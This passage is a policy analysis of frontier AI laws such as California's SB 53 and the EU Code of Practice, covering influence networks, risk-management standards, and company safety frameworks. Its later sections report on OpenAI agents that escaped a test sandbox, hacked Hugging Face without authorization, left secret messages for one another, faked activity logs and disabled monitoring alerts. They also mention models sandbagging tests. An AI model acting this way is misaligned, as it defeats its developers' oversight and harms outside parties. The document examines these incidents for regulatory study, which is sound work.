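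The working group had recommended other measures that SB 53 left out. It wanted companies to disclose how they acquired their training data and what effects their models had after release. It called for legal protection for independent researchers who test models, because it found that companies discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban the researchers. It also proposed thresholds based on a model's abilities and number of commercial users as well as computation. A law that followed the group more closely would have been broader than the companies' own frameworks.

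The committee named three outside sponsors of SB 53: Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth-led advocacy group; the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic issues. In California, a sponsor is an organization that formally backs a bill, usually by helping to develop it and campaigning for it. Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action were among the bill's supporters. The sponsors' formal role doesn't show which clauses they wrote. The committee described the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations, which suggests that the sponsors' main contribution was political.

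### An idea that came from scientists

The "evidence dilemma", the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long, also spread from one document to another, but it did not come from a company. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, set it out, and the California working group's report acknowledged it. The Assembly committee then quoted the international report on the first page of its analysis of SB 53, and in 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues used the dilemma to explain the law's design.

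A scientific report set out a problem and lawmakers looked for an answer, which is how shared expertise ought to work. But the argument favours a law that collects information over one that sets safety standards, so companies that wanted light rules could welcome it without having written any of it. Bengio apparently didn't think the dilemma ruled out stricter law, since he had supported SB 1047.

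### Where the Carnegie report's contributors went

The Carnegie report lists 13 writers and five advisers. Its affiliation notes record that six of the 18 have changed employers since working on it or during the project:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, from the Carnegie Endowment to Anthropic
- Dean Ball, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI
- Stephen Clare, from independent work to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder
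- Alasdair Phillips-Robins, from the Carnegie Endowment to Coefficient Giving
- Michael Chen, from the University of Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services
- Marta Ziosi, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute

The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, so some of this expertise went to the state. The people who moved to companies did not all share the same politics. Ball had written the 2025 proposal for private governance that used the risk of capture to argue against a central AI regulator.

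Cuéllar's career is the most closely connected to SB 53. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and co-led the 2025 study that informed the law, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He left the Carnegie Endowment in July, and Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer in August. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but both of his roles there began after Newsom signed the law, so neither could have shaped its text.

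The overlap affects how much weight to give assessments of the law. Singer helped write the report on which California based SB 53. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins described the law as a possible blueprint for other governments, and a year later both contributed to the Carnegie report that called it a critical first step. They know the law unusually well, but they were judging an approach that Singer had helped design.

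### Shared funders

CSIS notes that the same philanthropies funded some of the groups active in both Europe and the American states, though it doesn't name them. Shared funding could help explain why the groups use similar terms, but the funders may simply have looked for people who already agreed with one another.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's CSET received $97 million, almost all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Facebook's founders, and Cari Tuna, who is married to him. When Anthropic first raised money, in early 2021, Moskovitz was among its main investors.

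Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, alleged that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from the inside.

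Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. According to the documents, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, which weakens the idea that a donor paid for his government work. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already share their views. A funder with a stake in Anthropic paid for much of the research centre that two officials came from, and Anthropic liked a policy one of them worked on, but the case doesn't show that the funding led to the policy. It also concerns chip exports, not safety frameworks.

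Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny now runs RAND, a research organization whose work includes AI policy.

### What the interview study found

RAND hosted one of the most detailed studies of corporate influence on American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Gifts from RAND's supporters funded it. (The lead author, Kevin Wei, has the same name as a GovAI researcher who helped write the Carnegie report.) The study is based on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewers gave the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These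 were the most common answers.

| Channel | Meaning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through research funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
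| Media capture | Influence through press coverage and events | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel that best fits the spread of safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a company promoting a default approach to regulation, and some experts worried that such announcements set the agenda for lawmakers. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its own practices written into law because it would avoid spending more on compliance, while its competitors would have to meet the same standard. About a year and a half later, California enacted SB 53, which mostly has this effect for the largest companies.

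Other answers give less support to the idea of capture. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with bankers, which was a large part of Kwak's explanation. Seven did mention status, however, such as elected officials' wish to be close to famous technology executives.

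Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random or contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also looked only for harmful influence by companies. Philanthropic funders, which probably matter more to groups such as GovAI, were outside the study's scope, except where companies might work through think tanks. One interviewee said that an organization can support people who already agree with it without paying anyone to change their mind, which applies to both corporate and philanthropic money.

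Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, according to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website, and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common categories were influencing public debate and avoiding existing law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* adds that former policymakers have gone on to advise or work for AI companies.

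Birhane and colleagues most often encountered the arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. These are arguments for less regulation, whereas GovAI, METR and the sponsors of SB 53 mostly argued for more. The study is therefore better evidence that companies resist regulation than that safety researchers pass on the companies' concepts. Counting instances also can't show how a particular law would have read without them.

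### Telling expertise from capture

The groups between companies and legislators often look like opponents of regulatory capture, if capture means that industry turns policy against the public interest. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI and Meta opposed. The EU Code's chairs made outside evaluators the default over industry's objections. CSIS quotes Bengio as insisting that companies should not "grade their own homework".

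A group can disagree with the industry as a whole without being independent of every company, though. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its chief executive had asked governments for audits in 2023, so supporting SB 53 or audits is little evidence that a group is independent of Anthropic. SB 1047 is a better test because its sponsors had backed the bill before Wiener made any changes at Anthropic's request.

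Cognitive capture would be harder to see, because it would consist of options nobody thought to propose. Letting companies set their own thresholds does not seem to be an example, because researchers and advisers have proposed alternatives. In 2023, Anderljung, Hadfield and their co-authors suggested standards written by a wider group, and possibly licences. In 2026, the California advisers recommended state standards.

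The 2026 recommendations' narrower focus on catastrophic risk is a more plausible case, but it probably doesn't reflect the advisers' own assumptions. The 2025 working group wanted companies to report the wider effects of their models, and Nelson, one of the 2026 advisers, directs a research group on technology and social values.

The influence of shared experts also can't explain why the texts differ. Bommasani worked on the background to both the EU's and California's transparency rules, which require very different amounts of information.

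Drafts that record who proposed each change would be better evidence of influence than a list of affiliations. Senator Wiener's office could not say who had requested particular edits to SB 53. Comparing what people recommended before and after they took a job or a grant would also help, especially on questions where the funder's interest was clear.

A more direct test would be to give the same draft law to two panels, one from this network and one with no ties to it. If both panels missed the same dangers, the omissions would reflect the limits of current knowledge. If only the connected panel missed them, cognitive capture would be a better explanation. The second panel would be hard to recruit from AI policy alone. One of Wei's interviewees thought the field had few credible leaders who had no industry ties and wouldn't seek an industry job after leaving government. Some of the panel's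 members would have to come from older fields, such as aviation or nuclear safety.

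## Why standards and safety engineering did not supply the template

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power were measuring and limiting the dangers of their technologies decades before any AI company wrote a capability threshold. Standards bodies had also published general methods for managing risk, including some for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) observes that the companies' early safety frameworks generally neither built on the risk management literature nor referred to it. Lawmakers who borrowed from those frameworks therefore adopted terms that had developed largely separately from established risk management.

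### The vocabularies available in 2023

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers every kind of risk an organization faces. An organization that follows it sets its own criteria for how much risk it will take. It then identifies its risks, estimates how likely and how serious they are, compares them with the criteria and reduces those that are too high.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. One of the standard's options for dealing with a risk is to increase it to pursue an opportunity. That makes sense for a firm entering a new market, but it means that an AI company could follow ISO 31000 and still accept a serious danger to the public, although it should consider the views of others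 with a stake in the decision.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted this process to AI in ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, describes a management system for organizations that develop or use AI, and outside bodies can certify that an organization has one. In the United States, NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organization writes down why it is building a system, who has a stake in it and where people will use it.

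Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could hurt someone and trace the causes. They compare the system's risk with the tolerable risk, the level society accepts in a given setting. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI had some contact with this tradition. In 2022 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and several OpenAI employees published a hazard analysis framework for models that write code. But the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the following year rated models by their capabilities.

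### A failure rate and a threshold in words

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for dangerous failures. For example, if a control stops a machine when somebody reaches into it, engineers work out how much the control must reduce the danger and assign it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For controls that operate continuously or often, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter. At level 3, the limit is one in 10 million hours. If 10,000 machines with level 3 controls each run for 5,000 hours a year, there should be fewer than five dangerous failures a year in total.

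Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure records of parts such as relays and sensors. It is harder to estimate for software, which doesn't wear out and may contain a hidden bug that has no effect for years. IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on software development and testing methods that get stricter at each level. The older approach already had trouble estimating software failure rates before anyone applied it to AI.

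| | Safety integrity level 3 | OpenAI's High threshold in biology |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Dangerous failures of one control | Help that a model could give a novice |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Evidence | Failure records and development methods | Tests of the model's ability |
| What engineers must know first | What the control does and what counts as failure | Which steps an attacker needs help with |
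| What it leaves out | Attackers who try to defeat the control | How likely an attack is, and how many people it would hurt |

A capability threshold can be set without a history of disasters or a fixed use, but it requires a test that brings out what the model can do, and somebody has to decide what "meaningful" means.

### The critics

Siméon Campos, who later co-wrote the 2025 framework, attacked the companies' approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 25, 2023), a week before the Bletchley summit. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international committees. He mainly objected that capability thresholds describe symptoms of a risk without saying how large the risk is. One threshold at the time was help that most people with a life sciences degree could use to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would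 be fine if only 10 percent of them could use it. He thought nobody could answer without a limit on the risk itself, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity.

He also objected that the companies had no systematic way to find dangers they had not thought of. He noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible.

Campos also criticized what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company keep going if it considers itself more careful than its rivals. He thought every company would see itself that way, and he credited Anthropic with adopting only a weakened version. OpenAI and Anthropic later revised their frameworks to make some of their promises depend on what competitors do, which suggests that he was right to worry.

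Some of his evidence was much weaker. He informally polled forecasters and researchers he knew, and reported that they put the annual chance of human extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level at several percent, or as much as 5 percent. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company has applied that level's safeguards to relevant models since May 2025. The absence of a catastrophe since then can't refute an estimate of a few percent a year, but the poll gave little reason to believe it.

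Khlaaf's criticism starts from the setting in which a system is used. In a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, she proposed that AI developers adopt the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, so that engineers could analyse its hazards in those conditions. In 2025 she and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that companies and AI safety organizations had replaced established safety terms with ill-defined ones and so weakened the thresholds for acceptable risk, particularly in military uses. They thought societies should decide through democratic deliberation how much risk to human life is acceptable.

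Campos and colleagues tried to combine the two vocabularies. In their framework, a developer starts with a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as probability times severity over a period of time. The developer then links that limit to measures of the model's ability and of how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of the three determines the third.

Suppose the tolerance is a 2 percent chance per year that criminals shut down a power grid, and the chance without the new model is 1 percent. Experts estimate that a model passing a certain hacking test would add 3 percentage points without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove two of those three points. If the company can remove only one, it has to keep the model's ability lower. Campos and colleagues expect such shortfalls to be common, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

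They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as American aviation regulators do. The limit for catastrophic aircraft failures works out to less than one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

### What the older methods would need

The experts' estimate of 3 percentage points is the weak part of that calculation. Criminals have no long record of shutting down power grids with AI models, so the experts have no past rate to draw on. Campos replied to this objection with the history of nuclear power. In the 1970s, reactors had not failed often enough to establish a failure rate. Engineers estimated one anyway, using event trees, which follow what could happen after a fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. A source he quotes gives the US regulator's limit for serious damage to a reactor core as once in 10,000 years, and puts the best operating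 plants at about once in a million years.

The comparison with nuclear engineering holds only partly. Nuclear engineers could build up their estimates from pumps and valves with known failure rates. An attack with an AI model has few parts with known failure rates, and the attacker can change plans when something doesn't work. The estimates would rest mostly on expert judgment, and a company that wanted a low number could probably find experts to provide one. An explicit number would still be useful, since outsiders could challenge it in a way they can't challenge a word like "meaningful".

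The older methods' reliance on fixed uses is an even bigger problem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Campos admitted that ruling out risks is hard when a system operates in "the world". Khlaaf's approach would work well for a hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records. But the model's developer usually doesn't know about the hospital, and lawmakers wanted safeguards in place before the model reached anyone.

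Standards also depend on agreement, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on many questions in frontier AI safety because the technology changes so quickly. A detailed standard written in 2023 might have required companies to keep running tests that no longer measure anything useful.

It is also hard to test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model that underperforms on purpose may look the same as one that lacks the ability. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can answer narrow questions about what a model can do but can't show that it has no hidden aims. They would add evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, researchers with access to a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers, with false alarms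 on 1 percent of honest ones. Outside evaluators normally don't get that access.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. This made the companies' approach less reliable at the time laws were starting to depend on it.

### How SaferAI scored the companies

SaferAI turned the 2025 framework into 65 criteria and used them to assess twelve company frameworks. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, with the four areas weighted equally. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of danger, even if only as a scenario. A score of 0 means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 means it covers it moderately with important gaps, and 100 means it could hardly do better. Vague promises such as "may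 consider" score lower than firm ones. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

The scores are percentages from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. "Best of all" combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
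| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
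| Best of all | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 | 54 |

The last row helps test the argument that the older methods don't fit AI. In risk analysis, which needs estimates of probability, even the best practices combined reach only 39 percent. No company stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI came closest on severity, which it set at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say how likely such harm would have to be for it to stop. The lack of data is a reasonable excuse for this gap.

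Governance is different because a company doesn't need failure data to appoint a risk officer, form a risk committee or hire internal auditors. Combining the companies' best governance practices would give a score of 75 percent, but the median company scored 20 percent. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis are still being developed. If so, the novelty of AI explains the low scores in risk analysis much better than those in governance.

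The companies scored well in one area, the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve got at least 50 percent. That decision was central to their own concept, so they had thought about it most. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. None scored above 10 percent on finding unfamiliar dangers, which supports Campos's complaint from 2023. Only xAI published a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

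xAI also provided a striking example of a weakened promise. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

The scores have several limitations. SaferAI measured the companies against an ideal it wrote itself, and it had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The researchers scored whether a framework covers a subject, so a company with a dangerously high threshold could do well. Some judgments are also debatable. The researchers gave no company more than 10 percent for measurable limits on how often safeguards may fail, although xAI's rule about answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions looks like such a limit.

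SaferAI has published several editions of its ratings. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced them on a scale out of five and found every company far below the "strong" level, which began above four. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* covered the first results with the 65 criteria in July 2025. The table leaves out Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose own index that month used SaferAI's indicators but had its own experts do the grading. They graded the safety frameworks B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. These are letter grades from a different panel, so they can't be used to tell whether the percentages would have risen.

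Meta's framework had become more numerical by then. Under the April 2026 version, a model's score on a set of simple hacking challenges determines whether it is tested on harder ones, and a model below the cutoff counts as moderate risk at most. But the score still measures the model's ability, not the likelihood of an attack.

### Why the companies' terms prevailed

The best-documented explanation is that the companies had a text ready. Both the British government's 2023 guide and SB 53 built on companies' existing practices. *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, an autumn 2023 essay by an Anthropic employee, criticized people calling for a pause for having no coherent policy and presented responsible scaling policies as a concrete proposal. But that was an argument against a pause, and other texts were ready too. NIST's framework was eight months older than Anthropic's policy, and researchers at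 the University of California, Berkeley, had already adapted it to general-purpose AI. Anthropic's policy added a short statement of when the company would stop.

Timing probably helped company policies become the template. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before the Bletchley summit, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out six weeks after the summit. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The dates are consistent with that claim, but Anthropic has an interest in making it.

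The delay in European standards does not explain why the EU chose a code of practice for general-purpose models. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Those standards mainly concern systems with particular uses, such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the AI Act lets companies rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European standard that gives them a formal presumption of conformity. Legislators chose the code before the deadline passed, so the delay can explain only why the code may last longer than they intended. The delay had no obvious effect in California.

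Expertise is a plausible reason for lawmakers to have deferred to the companies, whose staff knew the models and could run the tests. But the staff apparently didn't draw on people who knew risk management, so lawmakers got good advice on what models can do and much less on how to decide whether a danger is acceptable.

Lobbying is the least documented explanation for the choice of terms. Seth and Sankarapu contrast SB 1047's checks with the disclosure rules in SB 53, which industry welcomed as flexible. This is evidence that companies wanted weaker checks, but not that any company asked lawmakers to avoid the terms of ISO or safety engineering. A company could easily accept ISO 31000, since it would set its own criteria under that standard too.

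The laws suggest that lawmakers' use of standards depended partly on how well they fit the system being regulated. In both South Korea and the EU, lawmakers turned to standards bodies when a system had a defined use. South Korea's ministry drew on NIST's framework and a national standards body's guideline for AI in fields such as hiring and medical devices, and the EU planned formal standards for high-risk systems. For the most capable models, the EU turned to a code that built on company practice. Korea's guideline on those models does weigh severity and likelihood, so the older terms were usable there too, at least for describing a risk.

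### Where the older terms survive

The EU Code uses the most vocabulary from standards and safety engineering. Signatories estimate probability and severity, sort risks into tiers, leave a safety margin and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument they must send to the AI Office is close to a safety case. They must also name the kinds of attackers their security should withstand. But each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as under ISO 31000, whereas in aviation the regulator sets it.

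California's law requires a large developer only to describe how it takes account of national and international standards. A developer could write that it organizes its list of risks under NIST's four functions and leave every threshold unchanged.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also puts numbers on severity but not on probability, though a safety engineer would want both. For probability, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". xAI's framework of August 2025 similarly referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53's draft at the time also used the figure of 100 deaths, so in this case the company may have borrowed from the lawmakers.

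## What laws about models miss in deployment and in systems

Safety engineers such as Heidy Khlaaf want developers to analyse hazards in the conditions where people will use a system. California's SB 53 applies at an earlier stage, to the trained model. A model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model plus whatever a company builds around it, such as instructions, content filters, monitoring and tools for searching the web or running programs. The institution that uses the system then decides which tasks to give it and who checks the results.

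Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, and an employer uses it to score 1,000 job applications. The model may have picked up a preference for phrases that men use more often than women, and the software firm may make this worse by telling the model to look for confidence. A recruiter who reads every application and treats the score as a second opinion can catch many of the errors, but nobody will catch them if the employer automatically rejects the 900 lowest-scoring applicants. The model is the same in both cases, so tests of the model alone can't show how many women the employer will wrongly reject.

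Laws use the word "deploy" in two senses, which causes some confusion. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. In laws about uses of AI, the deployer is the organization that uses the system, in this example the employer.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether an AI model is safe by looking at the model alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They concluded that most defences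 against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a related argument in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They proposed testing at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to society once it is widespread. For false information, evaluators would measure how often a system gets facts wrong, whether users believe the errors, and whether public knowledge suffers. Weidinger and colleagues found that few existing evaluations went beyond the first level. So researchers at a leading company had described this gap two years before SB 53.

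The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the argument some support. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. In its lawsuit, California blames the combination. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it knew of the models' dangers and still ran them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment with too little supervision. OpenAI concluded in its technical report, as CyberScoop describes it, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the model's own aims and behaviour) as of security.

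OpenAI's leaders have also compared AI safety to road safety, where seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison is partly right, but it also serves OpenAI's interest in having others share the work of making AI safe.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms are easiest to stop at the developer. Step-by-step help with a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting. If the developer blocks it, it does so for every user at once, while laboratories, DNA suppliers and health agencies would each have to build their own defences. Only the developer can prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A hospital that rents access to a model can't block answers for other users or protect the weights.

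Models also differ when the setting stays the same. In the test that OpenAI built after the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol often went after targets it had no permission to attack, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the difference is hard to explain if safety depends only on context. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is more defensible if it means that a safe model isn't enough, and that for many harms the model isn't the most useful place to act.

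### How the legal texts frame the problem

According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, SB 53 differs from bills aimed at businesses that use AI because it focuses on developers. Its duties depend on how much computation was used to train a model, and the transparency report is due when the developer releases the model. A bank or hospital that uses the model has no duties under the law.

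SB 53 mentions systems once, in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This protects the developer when someone else's software caused the harm, but the law puts no duty on whoever wrote that software.

The definition also counts harm one incident at a time. Suppose a model runs an investment scam without human supervision and takes $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, a total of $1.2 billion. The scam would pass the $1 billion mark if a court treated it as a single incident, but not if it treated each $6,000 fraud as a separate one. The July 2025 draft would have avoided the question, because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct".

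The table lists some of the harms that fall outside.

| Harm | Why SB 53 misses it | What might cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects women more often | Discrimination is not on the list of harmful conduct | Employment law, laws on uses of AI |
| Scams that each take a small sum | Each may be a separate incident | Criminal and consumer law |
| A chatbot encourages one person to hurt himself | Far fewer than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Consumer-protection suits |
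| A hospital lets a system change prescriptions unchecked | The hospital has no duties | Negligence law, laws on uses of AI |
| Trading agents from several firms cause a market crash | No listed conduct, and lost share value doesn't count as damage | Financial regulation |

The last row is the hardest case for any law about models. Each agent might follow its instructions and pass every test its developer ran, and the crash would come from how the agents react to one another. No developer, and no firm using the agents, controls the whole market.

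Most of the other omissions look deliberate. The 2023 paper that defined frontier models proposed rules for them as one part of a wider policy, and California's legislators considered discrimination separately. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill against AI discrimination failed, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. She later chaired the committee that tried to strengthen SB 53.

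### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *Senate Bill No. 53* defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
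3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI was testing how well at least two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so a report would have been due by August 5 at the latest.

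Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition that month and found that the first three kinds do not apply, because they require actual harm. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights would not have been reportable unless somebody was hurt. The agents' conduct closely matches the statute's list for the second kind, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody died, and the financial damage was limited. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes when the catastrophe happens, though someone could argue that it can materialize partly, in a small harm. The third kind is the most frustrating, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its models and the law still requires an injury.

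The fourth kind needs no injury, so the case turns on it. It has several conditions, and each is open to argument.

**Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log looks like deception, and if OpenAI used those logs to supervise the agents, it was also an attempt to subvert monitoring. Escaping through a software flaw is different, because it defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone.

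KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exclusion arguably does not apply, and theirs is the better reading.

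Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this incident was a long way from mass injury. The opposing argument is stronger now than when they wrote, since about 700 agents joined the attack and OpenAI reported it as the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". However, the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and the incident may have revealed a danger that was already there.

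On August 10, before METR published its findings about the logs, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't address the fourth kind of incident. The state's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the last condition, but the case was closer than the official's answer suggests.

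The developer must also decide all this before it reports. The state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what the event reveals about risk, until someone investigates, and that the purpose of a report is to start the investigation. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or reveal security failures. Their analysis also applies to New York and Illinois, which define the term identically.

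A later episode fits the fourth kind better. According to the state's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI. The company could still dispute whether the agents were deceptive and whether catastrophic risk had increased. Because reports to the state are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

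### Where the harm requirement came from

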